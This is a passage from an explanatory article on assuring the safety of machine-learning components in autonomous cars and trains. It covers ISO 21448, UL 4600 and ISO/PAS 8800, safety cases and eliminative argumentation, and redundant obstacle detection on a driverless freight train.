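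Testing the subsystems together helps, but it takes many more cases. If two subsystems each have 1,000 relevant conditions, testing them separately takes 2,000 cases, while testing every combination takes a million. Medicine offers a partial answer to Hobbs's comparison. Doctors still prescribe drugs whose mechanisms they do not fully understand, relying on trials and patients' reports of side effects. This helps them manage the gap in their understanding without closing it, and it works only if someone notices the bad interactions and reports them.

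In *Characteristics of Complex Systems*, Hobbs extended the concern beyond ML. He argued that safety-critical systems are becoming harder to predict and can cause harm more subtle than immediate injury, and he described how engineers can recognise such systems by their characteristics. The SCSWG, the working group he edits for, has published guidance on tools and techniques to replace or supplement traditional ones throughout a system's life. The first version includes an appendix on the inadequacies of the traditional ones. The group's SCSC page says that new complex systems also arise when people combine existing systems and then use the combination for safety purposes.

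Hobbs and Parsons described how the group's members tested the first version of the guidance by applying it to possible projects, were surprised by what they found, and changed the guidance as a result. By June 2026 the group had a draft of version 2.3. Such trials can show whether engineers are able to apply the advice, but not whether it prevents accidents.

### Searching for the unknown

Developers following ISO 21448 are meant to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios, which means finding scenarios nobody has thought of. Hobbs described the standard to Embedded as a "semi-structured" way of doing this. He also described a more structured kind of brainstorming, in which a team applies keywords such as "none", "less", "too early" and "too late" to each part of the system, asking, for example, what happens if the camera's input arrives too late. Hobbs thought the method pretty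 useless when an assessor first recommended it, but his team tried it and came to use it extensively.

The method might have saved the skateboarder. Applying the keyword "more" to a child's speed raises the question of what makes children go faster. But someone must first think of examining the child's speed, and Hobbs doubts that engineers are the right people for this. His wife tells him that engineers are "not sufficiently imaginative", and he agrees. When he suggested that White had probably never met a child skateboarding down a hill towards her car, she replied that she lived on a hill and had seen children on roller blades. She had different experience and within seconds had thought of a case similar to the one he considered unforeseeable. That is a good argument for including people other than engineers, though Hobbs still thinks that no team will foresee everything.

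The deeper problem is the number of rare situations. Hobbs cited Philip Koopman, a safety researcher who describes road hazards as having a long tail, meaning that a great many of them are individually rare but together common enough to matter. Hobbs gave the example of an aircraft landing on the road. Almost no car will ever encounter this, but over ten years some car somewhere will.

A simplified calculation shows how much risk a long tail of rare situations can add. Suppose a car meets each of 10,000 such situations once in a billion miles on average. It then meets one of them about every 100,000 miles. Now suppose the developer drives a billion test miles and fixes every problem after meeting it once. The chance of missing any particular situation is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, so roughly 3,700 remain, and cars will still meet one of these every 270,000 miles or so. If one such encounter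 in a hundred killed someone, these situations alone would cause a death every 27 million miles, about three times the overall rate on US roads. The real tail is probably harder to deal with, because some situations are far rarer than others. BlackBerry QNX cites an estimate by Koopman that validation might take a trillion miles of road testing.

Hobbs asked whether it makes sense to teach every car about landing aircraft, given the limited memory on board. But a car may not need to learn each situation separately. The rule "Stop for any large object in the road" covers an aircraft, a fallen tree and a person in a chicken costume (BlackBerry QNX's example). However, a car with a general enough rule keeps stopping for things that don't matter, which is the difficulty in Hobbs's version of the Uber story.

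Developers can also reduce how much they need to foresee by limiting where and when the car drives itself. A slow shuttle on a fenced route will meet few skateboarders and can stop within a few metres if one appears. But these limits make the car less useful, and they don't prevent every unexpected event. *Closing the gaps*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, argues more broadly that technical measures alone cannot make the remaining risk of such complex systems tolerable, and that operating procedures, safety management and regulation must also contribute.

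Monitoring after release is the other part of the reply to Hobbs, and ISO 21448 devotes a clause to it. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would meet about 500 of the illustration's rare situations every year. Most would probably end harmlessly, and the developer could correct the software in every car after the first report. But someone has to recognise the event. If Hobbs's imaginary car had narrowly missed the skateboarder, it would have logged its final decision as an ordinary encounter with a paper bag. To find the problem, the developer would also need to record the recogniser's figure of 87 per cent, and have the car report every case in which the recogniser identified a probable child and a later rule overruled it.

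## UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800: arguing that a system is safe

A developer who has searched hard for dangerous scenarios still has to persuade someone else that the search was good enough. Under UL 4600, approval depends on using a safety case to persuade an independent assessor.

### Why Hobbs prefers UL 4600

Speaking to Embedded, Hobbs summed up the attitude behind goal-based standards as "We don't care how you build your system." Developers may choose any language, tool or technique, so his objection to outdated lists does not apply to these standards.

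Hobbs admitted that a non-prescriptive standard makes life harder for everybody. Under a prescriptive one, the developer and the assessor can work through the same checklist. Without that, the developer has to work out what would be convincing, and the assessor has to judge it. Hobbs still called this "a much more honest approach". His reason seems to be that the assessor then judges the product itself, whereas a completed checklist shows only that the developer used the techniques.

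The contrast is less sharp than Hobbs made it sound. Diemert and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, list both ISO 26262 and UL 4600 among the standards that require an assurance case. ISO 26262 differs in also having tables of techniques, though UL 4600 has checklists. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied UL 4600 to driverless freight trains and noted that its checklists focus on cars and may need revision for other vehicles.

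These lists mostly cover situations to think about, not techniques to use. In one example Hobbs gave from the standard, a building is on fire, fire engines and hoses are in the road, and people are milling about. One of them has used a phone to summon an autonomous car, which has to drive on the wrong side of the road to get there. The developer must explain how the car would cope, but can choose the technique. UL 4600 also has no numerical targets like those for SILs, so developers have to defend their own idea of "acceptably safe".

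### Claims first, evidence second

Hawkins (2025) writes in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim goes at the top and branches into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

Hobbs showed Embedded such a diagram. The top claim was that a product is sufficiently safe for deployment, provided that customers use it as its safety manual specifies. Four claims supported it:

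- The developer has identified the hazards and risks.
- The developer has adequately mitigated them.
- Customers have enough information to use the product safely.
- The developer followed a controlled process.

Each of these claims divides into further claims. For example, the claim about customers includes a promise that if one of them reports a bug in 25 years, the developer will be able to reproduce it.

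At this stage the diagram contains no evidence. Hobbs first takes it to everyone with a stake in the product and asks, "If I had the evidence for this argument, would that convince you?" They usually want something more, so he adds it. The team looks for evidence only after everyone agrees on the argument. A team that starts with the evidence is likely to build its argument around whatever it already has. If it has a million miles of test driving, it may never ask which situations the driving didn't cover.

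Hobbs then questions the evidence. One claim in his example is that the developer has a plan for tracking the remaining risks once customers are using the product. A copy of the plan would support this claim, but he would also ask whether anyone had approved or used it, and whether the engineers knew it existed.

The table below applies the same pattern to a pedestrian detector. It is an illustration and does not come from Hobbs.

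| Claim | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The code that runs the network is correct | Code reviews and unit tests | Small, as with any well-tested program |
| The team knows when the detector might miss someone | Workshops, road driving, accident records | Nobody can list what nobody has thought of |
| The images represent the roads where the car will drive | Counts by weather, light and type of pedestrian | The team chose the categories |
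| The detector finds people in those conditions | Results on images kept out of training | A new scene may differ in a way that matters only to the network |
| It finds them for the right reasons | Tests that change the background | The team may not test the background feature that matters |
| The rest of the car can cope with a miss | Radar, a second detector, a speed limit | Everything may miss the same person |

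The evidence is good for the code but much weaker for what the network has learned. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, suggest strengthening the weaker evidence by dividing the operating conditions into very small sets, each with its own requirement and tests. One set might be wheelchair users crossing a wet road at night. The developer could then show that the training images cover each set and that the detector works in those conditions.

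Even so, they expect such measures to bring a single ML component only to the level of ordinary quality management, or perhaps to a low integrity level. Reaching a higher level requires other components that catch its errors. Automatic braking for pedestrians needs ASIL C or D, so its safety case would depend heavily on the claim that the rest of the car can cope when the ML component misses a pedestrian.

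### Looking for evidence that the system is unsafe

Hobbs uses a game to show why a well-organised argument can still mislead the people who write it. He shows an audience the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and asks them to work out his rule by suggesting numbers that might come next. The rule is that each number must be larger than the one before. The audience tries 12, 14 and 16, all of which he accepts, but when they say the rule is even numbers, he tells them it isn't. They try a few more numbers and propose "plus two", which is also wrong. Some groups of customers have got past 40 before somebody said 137, to be awkward, and found that it worked too.

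The players suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to look only for evidence that supports what they already believe. Their guesses fitted both their own rule and the real one, so they could distinguish the two only by trying a guess they expected to fail. The German cars that learned to steer by advertisements had the same problem. Changing one advertisement would have tested what the cars relied on in a way that more successful laps of the first track could not, just as trying 137 would have tested the players' rule better than another even number.

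An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. QNX therefore turned the task round, as Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, described. The company had prepared six assurance cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, and all of them had satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification it added a method from Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University, called eliminative induction. Engineers write down every reason they can think of to doubt the argument, and their confidence grows as they eliminate those doubts. A doubt can take three forms:

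- **Rebutting:** the claim is false.
- **Undermining:** the evidence is wrong.
- **Undercutting:** the claim and the evidence may both be right, but one does not follow from the other. A detector's high score on daytime images, for example, says little about how it performs at night.

QNX found more than twenty problems that its earlier cases had missed; Hobbs later told Embedded that there were about 25. The company fixed some immediately. For others, it made thirteen formal requests to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In each request, QNX admitted a departure from the standard and set out a plan to correct it.

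In one case, programmers had to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submitted a change for review. They said they did this when asked, and a spot check supported their answer. But when QNX asked if they could think of any occasion when it hadn't happened, some said that people didn't always publish new results after revising the code. This had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report. Other doubts revealed that safety bulletins sometimes reached customers late and that tests with injected faults did not truly represent the random errors in real use.

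Hobbs conceded that ordinary audits could have found the problems he described. No second team searched the same product in the usual way for comparison, so any fresh review might have found some of them. Still, none of them had appeared in six accepted safety cases, which supports his warning about confirmation bias. The method may find less in an ML component, because QNX's programmers already knew about the missing check results and only needed to be asked the right question, whereas nobody may know what a network has learned to rely on. The people who collected and labelled the images might still have useful concerns.

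QNX took its results to the people responsible for GSN, and Hobbs told Embedded that doubt is now part of the standard. In 2019 he had complained that GSN could mark a claim as doubtful but could not handle the implications. The SCSC published version 3 of the standard in May 2021, which fits his account, although others were working on the same problem. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) also recommend vigorous, sceptical debate as the best defence against confirmation bias.

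### From first design to daily use

Many companies write the safety case at the end of a project, when changing the product is expensive. Hobbs, Joyce and Diemert (2024), in *Driving the Development Process from the Safety Case*, recommend starting early and adding to it as the work goes on. They used this approach to derive safety requirements, influence the design and decide what to test, and reported benefits in industries from cars to nuclear energy. Starting early could be especially useful for ML, because a team that discovers at the end that it has too few images of wheelchair users must collect more, retrain the network and test it again.

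The safety case can also stay in use after approval. At the Canadian flight school that Hobbs described in the same year, student pilots have to taxi, fly and refuel aircraft by themselves. The school treated each incident report as a challenge to a claim or piece of evidence in its safety case. It took corrective action in response to each challenge and updated the case as its procedures changed. A car maker could treat near misses the same way.

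A single discovery can also damage many parts of an argument at once. After issuing a safety case, one company found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that used it. A GSN diagram branches like a tree, so it does not show that distant branches depend on the same equipment. In their paper on sensitivity analysis, Hobbs and colleagues proposed a way to find such weak points in advance.

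Engineers first estimate their confidence in each piece of evidence (*x*) and how strongly it would support the claim if it were correct (*v*). When each piece supports the claim independently, the confidence in the claim is:

1 − (1 − k)(1 − x₁v₁)(1 − x₂v₂)…

Here *k* is the confidence the claim would deserve without any of this evidence. In the paper's example, engineers are 90 per cent confident in some test results, but the tests have a strength of only 17 per cent because they cover so few cases. A mathematical proof has a strength of 100 per cent because it would establish the claim if correct, but nobody has checked it fully, so confidence in it is 50 per cent. If *k* is zero, confidence in the claim is about 58 per cent. Perfect confidence in the test results would add less than one percentage point. Raising confidence in the proof to 90 per cent would bring the total to about 92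 per cent, so the engineers should check the proof.

Many claims instead need all their supporting claims to be true, which makes shared evidence dangerous. In a simple case where the confidences multiply, three supporting claims at 95 per cent give an overall confidence of 86 per cent. If a mistake halves the confidence in one of them, overall confidence falls to 43 per cent. If all three relied on the same faulty equipment and each confidence is halved, it falls to 11 per cent.

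To find these connections, Hobbs and colleagues labelled each piece of evidence with its author, its approver, the equipment used and the relevant dates. A program searched for suspicious patterns, then reduced confidence wherever the same person or equipment appeared. They tried it on an invented 105-element safety case for the train controller with an independent monitor. The program flagged that a fictional engineer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page report within three hours of receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and when the program reduced confidence in all her approvals, confidence in the top claim fell by 68 per cent.

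The estimates are rough, so the method relies on relative changes rather than absolute figures. It still needs a trial on a real safety case, and a reviewer could defeat it by leaving a report unread for two days before approving it. The method would also suit training data well, though Hobbs and colleagues did not apply it there. If one contractor labelled both the training and test images and missed wheelchair users in both, the tests would count the network as correct when it missed them too.

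### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle, while ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on its AI components. The central idea of ISO/PAS 8800 is the output insufficiency. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, explain this as a dangerous wrong output caused by how developers trained or specified a component, rather than by a software bug. For example, a detector has an output insufficiency if it misses wheelchair users because its training data included too few of them.

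ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a safety lifecycle for AI. Developers turn what the vehicle needs from the AI component into requirements for the component and its data. They choose a design, collect and check the data, and train and test the component. They then look for the causes of any output insufficiencies and return to an earlier step if necessary. They bring the evidence together in an assurance argument, and monitoring continues after release.

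ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, neither of which provides a full lifecycle for AI. According to Thomas and Conrad, it addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour that could result from output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in an AI component.

Hobbs's opinion of ISO/PAS 8800 is harder to establish. The sensitivity paper does not mention it, so the place to look is the third edition of his textbook. His complaints about other standards can still be used to assess ISO/PAS 8800, but the assessment here is not his.

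ISO/PAS 8800 does well on two of them, because it covers harm that occurs without a malfunction and requires an argument as well as a process. It also mostly specifies what developers must achieve without saying how, so it should stay useful for longer than a list of techniques. It addresses Hobbs's worry about intellectual debt less well. Developers have to consider the effects of an AI component on the whole vehicle, but this does not enable them to predict how two learned components will interact.

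The freedom that Hobbs values also leaves developers with less advice on how to meet the requirements. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve industry professionals and researchers for their master's thesis. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for following it, and difficulties arose throughout development. Twelve interviews cannot represent an industry, and the specification was less than two years old, but the interviews suggest that many developers would welcome more advice.

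### Do safety cases work?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, found surprisingly little evidence that safety cases work. The three researchers are not hostile to the idea, as they work at the University of York, where much of the theory of safety cases originated. They described reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes and warned that the field risked a "crisis of legitimacy". Some critics think the money would be better spent on detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry.

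This criticism also applies to Hobbs, because his evidence comes mainly from projects that he or his co-authors worked on. But it does not show that prescriptive standards are better. Habli and colleagues point out that most safety activities lack good evidence, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. Hawkins later named three common weaknesses in safety cases: confirmation bias, writing the case after the fact and treating it as paperwork. He expects better working methods to help more than new notations, which fits Hobbs's advice to start early and look for doubts.

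ML raises a harder problem, because even a careful team may have no convincing evidence for some claims. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, so engineers also need to understand how a critical component works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for ML, which helps to explain why Hobbs thought the question of how to assure ML was partly unanswerable.

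A safety case can still support the narrower claim that the whole system stays safe when the ML component is wrong. To make that case, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the ML component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can assure in the usual way. This is difficult for a pedestrian detector, because a guard that checks whether the road is clear also has to recognise people and may need ML to do so.

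### The freight train

Peleska and colleagues worked through an example in which this approach looks feasible. They designed a freight train that runs on open track without a driver or other staff. It uses ML only for perception, chiefly to detect obstacles. Conventional software slows the train if an obstacle is far away, stops it if the obstacle stays there, and applies the emergency brakes if the obstacle is too close for normal braking.

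Each obstacle detector has two channels that use different methods, such as a neural network and conventional image processing. If the channels keep contradicting each other, the detector reports a failure and the train switches to a more cautious mode. Three of these detectors must agree before the train accepts their result. Peleska and colleagues calculated that such a system could miss obstacles at a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the SIL 3 target.

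They concluded that existing railway standards, together with UL 4600 and ISO 21448, would allow certification of such freight trains and of metro trains. They ruled out certifying high-speed passenger trains because reliable figures for camera-based detection exist only up to 120 km/h. The study was a thought experiment, so no certification body has tested the conclusion.

The result depends on the channels making their mistakes independently. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if the second channel also misses one in ten of the obstacles that the first misses, perhaps because of fog, both will miss one obstacle in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Peleska and colleagues recognised this and proposed a statistical test to check that the two channels reach their answers for different reasons.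 For example, one might recognise a vehicle by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille.

The safety target is also debatable. Thomas and Conrad report that different analyses of driverless trains have reached different safety objectives. The human driver is an uncertain benchmark too. One study found that drivers could avoid only 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

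A car is a harder case than a train. The signalling system keeps other trains away, and people should be on the track only at level crossings and construction sites. A car shares the road with pedestrians and other vehicles all the time, and stopping whenever its detectors disagree would itself be dangerous.

Hobbs's skateboard example also casts doubt on the study's assumption that there would be no gap between what the conventional software was specified to do and what it ought to do. Peleska and colleagues expected no gap because formal models would define the software's behaviour completely. In Hobbs's example, the recogniser correctly identified the child, but a programmed rule overrode it. A safety case for the train would therefore have to include scrutiny of the braking rules as well as the obstacle detectors.
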